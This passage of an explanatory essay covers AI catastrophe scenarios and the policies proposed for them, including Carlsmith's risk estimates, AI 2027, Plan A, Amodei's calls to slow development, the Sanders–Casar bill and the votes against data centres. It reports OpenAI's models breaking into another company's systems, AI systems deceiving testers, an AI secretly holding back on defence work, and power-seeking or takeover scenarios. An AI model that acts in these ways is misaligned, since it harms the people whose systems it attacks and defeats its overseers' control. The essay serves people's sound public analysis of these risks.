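| Making it safe is much harder than making a dangerous version that still looks attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of these systems seek power in harmful ways | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has lost power | 40% |
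| The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

These multiply to about 5%, which Carlsmith raised to more than 10% the following year. Researchers who reviewed his report supplied their own numbers, and their totals ranged from far below 1% to more than 77%. The method did not produce agreement, but it shows which steps the reviewers disagreed about. As described above, people may forget how much a shared cause links the steps. Precise numbers can also look better founded than they are. Geoffrey Hinton, who puts the danger from AI at 10–20%, told CNN that anyone who gives such estimates is making a wild guess.

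Finally, people can focus on the steps they disagree about. When Kokotajlo challenged Buterin to write a whole scenario, some readers thought this fair, because Kokotajlo had done the hard work and most of his critics had not. Others thought it would drive critics away, since someone can usefully object to one step without predicting the next ten years of politics and technology. The argument over whether an AI could secretly hold back on defence work supports the second group, since it concerned a single step and Kokotajlo conceded part of it.

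Two people may agree on how much land a terawatt of solar power needs, and that people die without enough food, but disagree about whether governments would let solar farms replace farmland. They need a story that explains which country gives up its fields first, who profits, how its voters get food that winter and what neighbouring countries do when grain shipments stop. More detail about computer chips wouldn't help resolve that disagreement.

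## What policymakers and campaigners do with the stories

Governments can use a story about the future without believing it will come true. In scenario planning, planners write several contrasting futures and ask how a policy would turn out in each. They prefer a policy that does tolerably well in all of them to one that is ideal in the most likely future but ruinous in another. Herman Kahn brought the method into military planning at RAND in the 1950s, and the oil company Shell made it famous. In the early 1970s, Shell's planners, led by Pierre Wack, asked managers to think through a sudden jump in the oil price. By Wack's account, the company adapted faster than its rivals when the price jumped in 1973.

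The number of scenarios people consider can affect which investments they favour. In field experiments published in 2015, Shardul Phadnis and colleagues asked transport experts to judge long-term investments before and after working with scenarios. Experts who worked with a single scenario came to favour an investment that would be useful in it and turned against one that would not. Those who worked through several came to prefer investments they could adapt later.

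### One story or five

*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, describes five futures that differ mainly in how fast AI improves and how many organisations control it. In "The Plateau", companies run out of good training data and investors lose interest. In one ending, cheap AI spreads to everyone's phone. In the other, a group of researchers strips the safeguards from a free model and hackers use the altered versions. In "Big AI", a few American firms become so dominant that governments may be unable to challenge them.

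The timeline in "The Plateau", where progress stalls and funding for huge data centres runs out by late 2026, is already out of date. A planner can ignore the dates and still ask which laws would suit a stall in 2030. *AI 2027* is harder to use this way because its two endings share the same fast start, so neither helps much in planning for a slower future.

Vice President JD Vance told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read *AI 2027*. Douthat asked whether the United States could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might carry on. In the scenario, the same fear helps lead both countries to disaster, so Vance had read the warning but not adopted its lesson. Showing that a scenario changed a decision requires evidence like that connecting *WarGames* to Reagan's directive on computer security.

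Research on other subjects suggests that stories influence most readers only slightly. In 2016, Kurt Braddock and James Price Dillard combined the results of dozens of experiments and found that stories shift beliefs, attitudes and intentions, with average correlations of roughly 0.2. Few of those stories required readers to accept anything as strange as human extinction.

### Plan A

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published Plan A, a successor to *AI 2027*. Scott Alexander, who contributed to both, describes it in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) as a wish list rather than another prediction. It starts in a world like the one in *AI 2027* and runs to 2040. In the scenario, the American government makes only good choices, while every other country acts in its own interest, including by cheating.

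The central idea is an agreement between the United States and China that doesn't require either to trust the other. Both would control where new AI chips go, track down existing ones and move them all to licensed data centres that the other can inspect. The AI Futures Project thinks they could find 98.5% of existing chips, since most are in huge buildings that use as much power as a city. It estimates that a country would need more than a decade to build a dangerous AI with the remaining chips.

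The two governments then raise a shared limit on AI's abilities, stopping in the mid-2030s at about the level of the best human experts. They spend several years using systems at that level, under guard, to learn how to make more powerful ones safe. Alexander doesn't want the agreement to have to last much longer than that. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in 2026, three years after Russia suspended it.

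Plan A also deals with displacement, though mostly in passing. Governments confine AI-driven industrial growth to special economic zones that all the parties monitor. *AI 2027* has special zones too, but governments waive the usual rules there and the machines eventually outgrow them. Plan A depends on the boundaries holding under extraordinary pressure. To show why growth needs monitoring, Alexander imagines an American economy that grows by 150% a year. After ten years it would be about 9,500 times as large. If 1,000 square kilometres of factories and solar farms grew at the same rate, they would cover 9.5 million square kilometres, about the area of China. Much of the growth could come from software and medicine, which need little land, but even a hundredth of that area would be larger than Portugal.

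Under Plan A, people who lose their jobs receive a "citizen's dividend", which starts at $25,000 a year in 2033. Paying that to 340 million Americans would cost $8.5 trillion a year, more than a quarter of what the country now produces, so the plan depends on the rapid growth it describes. The dividend also rises with the supply of computing power. This works if nearly everything else gets cheaper, as Plan A assumes, but it would protect people poorly if computing became cheap while solar farms made food expensive. A dividend tied to land rents would be safer.

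### After the September warnings

A few days after Coxon resigned from Anthropic, its chief executive called for the industry to slow down. His reasons, given in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), were that AI had begun to speed up its own development that summer and that OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of AI agents could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

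He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each leading company with the same access as an employee, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits to the pace of progress, and that governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. He did not want to stop training new models.

The first step has gone furthest. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei reports that Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from late September, encourages similar arrangements elsewhere. Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. On the third step, Washington has moved to set up a hotline with Beijing for reporting AI incidents, which is far less than Plan A's shared inspections.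 Amodei has also outlined principles for a law, including a speed limit on self-improving AI, but he still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went much further on 23 September, when they unveiled a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Companies would need the department's approval before releasing advanced systems. According to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), some violations could carry up to 20 years in prison.

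The bill's definition of superintelligence would probably cause trouble. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary, includes any AI that can "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks. That is a much lower bar than being far better than the best humans at nearly everything, and a court might decide that products already on sale meet it. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists warning signs that the bill would also prohibit, including the capacity to deceive people, which researchers have already seen in tests. Casar nevertheless said the bill would not pause all AI.

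The bill had no number when its sponsors unveiled it, and Fortune thought it unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. Unless Congress passes it before the session ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to introduce it again. Even some natural allies had reservations. The head of the campaign group Alliance for Secure AI praised Sanders and Casar for taking the danger seriously but told Roll Call that he wanted "a more measured approach".

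### Whether AI companies gain from the warnings

Many people suspect that AI companies talk about extinction to get rules that hold back their rivals. A large company can afford auditors and lawyers more easily than a start-up. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei called for a slower race while his own company was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf agrees that competition makes AI more dangerous, but he doesn't think the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. Amodei acknowledges that people have accused him of seeking an advantage over rivals in this way. His statement that companies could slow down together without losing any commercial advantage did little to calm them.

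The usual answer to the claim that the warnings are marketing is that no sensible company would advertise this way. *The American People Really Hate Data Centers*, a LessWrong post, makes this argument, calling the warnings "beyond terrible as marketing". That is probably right about customers, but investors may react differently, since a product that could overpower humanity also sounds valuable.

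Warnings that go against the speaker's own interests are better evidence of sincerity. Coxon left before any of his shares had vested. Current employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the Sanders and Casar bill, which would ban the systems their employers are racing to build. This does not clear the executives of self-interest, since they can believe in the danger and still prefer the remedy that suits them.

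A proposed rule is easier to judge than the motive behind it. Suppose one company is six months ahead of another. If a law limits both to the same slow rate of improvement, the leader stays ahead. If the law instead caps what any AI may do, as Plan A does, the second company catches up. A speed limit therefore deserves more suspicion than a cap when the leading company proposes it, though it could still make everyone safer.

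### The votes on data centres

While Congress debated bills that were unlikely to pass, towns and counties were already restricting construction. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten American states decided 41 local measures about data centres and sided against the industry in 40. They rejected 13 that would have helped or endorsed data centres, though Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) quotes CNBC's description of all 41 as proposed restrictions. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports that they approved 27 that limited or opposed construction, including five complete bans and twelve partial ones. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters turned down a proposed review of large developments. Nine of the 41 measures were only advisory.

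A measure in Grove City, Ohio, comes closest to regulating what the displacement scenarios describe. Residents must now approve any development that uses more than 50 acres, 20 MW of electricity or 500,000 gallons of water a day. That much water would meet the basic needs of about 38,000 people. The land limit gives the town little control, though. A data centre drawing a steady 20 MW could easily fit on 50 acres. A solar farm to supply it would cover about 500 acres, but the builder could put it in another county.

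These votes took place where people were already arguing about data centres, so they don't represent the whole country. But national polls also show opposition. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports that 71% opposed a local data centre in March, while 53% opposed a local nuclear power plant. In POLITICO's *Poll* (2026), the share who opposed a data centre within three miles of home rose from 28% in January to 50% in October. NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026) reports that more than 530 counties and towns have restricted or banned them.

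### Bills, water, farmland or fear of AI

When Gallup asked opponents for their reasons in April, half mentioned the resources data centres use. Water and energy each came up in 18% of answers. About a fifth mentioned local quality of life, and a similar share mentioned costs, including the 15% who named higher utility bills. Farmland was a smaller theme, which the Washington Examiner's *Majority of Americans oppose AI data centers being built in their areas* lists with forests among the resources people named. Most of the remaining answers concerned AI itself.

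Pollsters disagree about how much energy bills matter. Mike Greenfield, whose firm Embold Research also polls on data centres, told Pluribus News that opposition is "mostly about energy costs" (*Data centers plunge in popularity as energy costs rise*). The Harvard political scientist Stephen Ansolabehere expected to find the same, but he told Axios that people cared as much about jobs and growth as about prices (*Electricity rates aren't top concern about data centers, poll shows*, 2026). Gallup's figures also suggest that worry about the environment explains more of the opposition than worry about bills. Opposition was 26 points higher among people who worried about the environment than among those who didn't, but only 8 points higher among people who worried about affording energy.

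The LessWrong post argues instead that people dislike data centres because they distrust AI, technology companies and big money, and then look for a respectable reason. Its main evidence is that Americans would rather live near a coal plant than a data centre, although the coal plant does far more harm to its neighbours. This shows that physical harm can't explain all of the opposition, but people may also misjudge the harm. The writer worries about extinction and would like to find that voters do too, but concludes that this fear plays only a small part.

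The timing supports that conclusion, since Gallup measured 71% opposition six months before Coxon's post. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* (2026) found that opposition rose 12 points between the spring and the summer, while the share who wanted more regulation of AI stayed at 68%. A growing wish to regulate AI therefore probably didn't cause the rise.

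All these polls sampled the general public, not the people who voted on the 41 measures. News reports on the ballots fit the polls fairly well. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) mentions water, electricity, noise and the amount of land, and *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) adds the economic effects of AI. Most voters seem to have been protecting their town, with farmland as one of several concerns.

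### Allies with different aims

People worried about extinction and people worried about their local water supply can support the same law. Bernie Sanders tried to unite them with a March 2026 bill to halt construction of AI data centres across the country. *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (Sanders, 2026) quotes Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of the chance that AI wipes out humanity. The ban would end only once Congress passed laws to review AI products for safety, share the wealth they create, protect household electricity bills and let communities refuse a site. Food & Water Watch, an environmental group, welcomed the bill, but the Guardian considered it highly unlikely to pass the Senate (*Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*).

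The bill also wrongly describes Meta's Louisiana data centre as the size of Manhattan, which is more than five times the planned 11 square kilometres. A more useful clause would require quarterly public reports on each site's water, energy and heat. But the bill sets no limit on the total land or power that data centres may use once the ban ends.

The alliance could break up if a company offered to build a quiet site that cooled its chips with air and paid for its own power. That might satisfy the neighbours, but it would do nothing for people who fear the AI being trained there. The two groups also differ over where else companies might build. The LessWrong post says that some people who worry about extinction support the local campaigns, and argues that they are mistaken because companies would build in places such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia instead. Moving a data centre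 from Ohio to the Arabian desert would spare farmland, but it could increase the risk from superintelligence by making the AI harder for American regulators to inspect.

### Matching policies to scenarios

The table lists the main proposals and the scenario each is meant to address. The last column covers whether each policy would still be worth having if there were no AI catastrophe to prevent.

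| Policy | Scenario it answers | What would defeat it | Useful if every scenario is wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoning and farmland protection | AI companies outbid farmers for land | Exemptions, or an AI that ignores the law | Yes, it protects food supplies from any developer |
| Caps on energy use and waste heat | Industry overheats the planet | Countries that refuse to join | Energy caps partly, heat caps hardly at all |
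| Sharing income from land and AI | People can't afford food | Governments that no longer need their citizens | Yes, if wealth is very unequal |
| Limits on computing power | A race to superintelligence, or a very fast build-out | Hidden chips and more efficient AI | Mostly no |
| A halt to superintelligence | A takeover as in *AI 2027*, or the loss of sunlight | A country that carries on in secret | Mostly no |

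Farmland protection has few drawbacks relative to its benefits. A basic diet for everyone needs only part of the world's cropland, and there is plenty of desert to build on. Some landowners would lose the chance to lease their fields to solar developers. Local governments can also use their ordinary planning powers to reject projects that don't fit their plans for water, energy or heat, as the AI Now Institute advises. None of this would stop a superintelligence that had already taken control of the government, but it would make gradual displacement much harder.

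A cap on waste heat would have almost no effect today, so no company has much to lose from one yet, which is a reason to agree on it early. Countries agreed in 1959 to keep military bases out of Antarctica partly because nobody had much to gain there. If governments capped the new heat from data centres at 19 TW, a hundredth of the amount that would match a doubling of carbon dioxide, data centres could grow about 350-fold before reaching the limit. That would take 37 years at the 2025 growth rate. Pollution rules and a requirement to use new low-carbon power would do more good now, because data centres' emissions are already likely to cause deaths.

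Income sharing depends on who owns the assets. In June Sanders proposed a public wealth fund, financed by a one-time tax on the shares of the largest AI companies. The fund would give the public a claim on AI profits while those companies did well. A tax on land rents would be a better defence against expensive food.

Limits on computing power and a halt to superintelligence are more like insurance. If the dangers are real, these measures could matter more than everything else in the table. If not, people would wait longer for cures and other benefits. In "The Plateau", a narrow ban on superintelligence would delay almost nothing, because nobody could build one anyway. In a future of fast progress, it could delay a great deal, but the danger is also greatest there. A ban as broad as the one Sanders and Casar propose would cause long delays in both futures, since it could cover useful systems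 that fall far short of superintelligence.

Even a perfectly enforced halt would not prevent the catastrophe in Critch's story. The companies in it could take over mining, construction and farming with AI that is merely cheaper and faster than people, and keep building. Stopping them would take land law, pollution limits and a government willing to enforce both.

The case for embedded evaluators and incident reports doesn't depend on any one catastrophe scenario. OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems, which involved neither seizing land nor attempting to take over the world, and an outsider with access to the tests might have caught them sooner.
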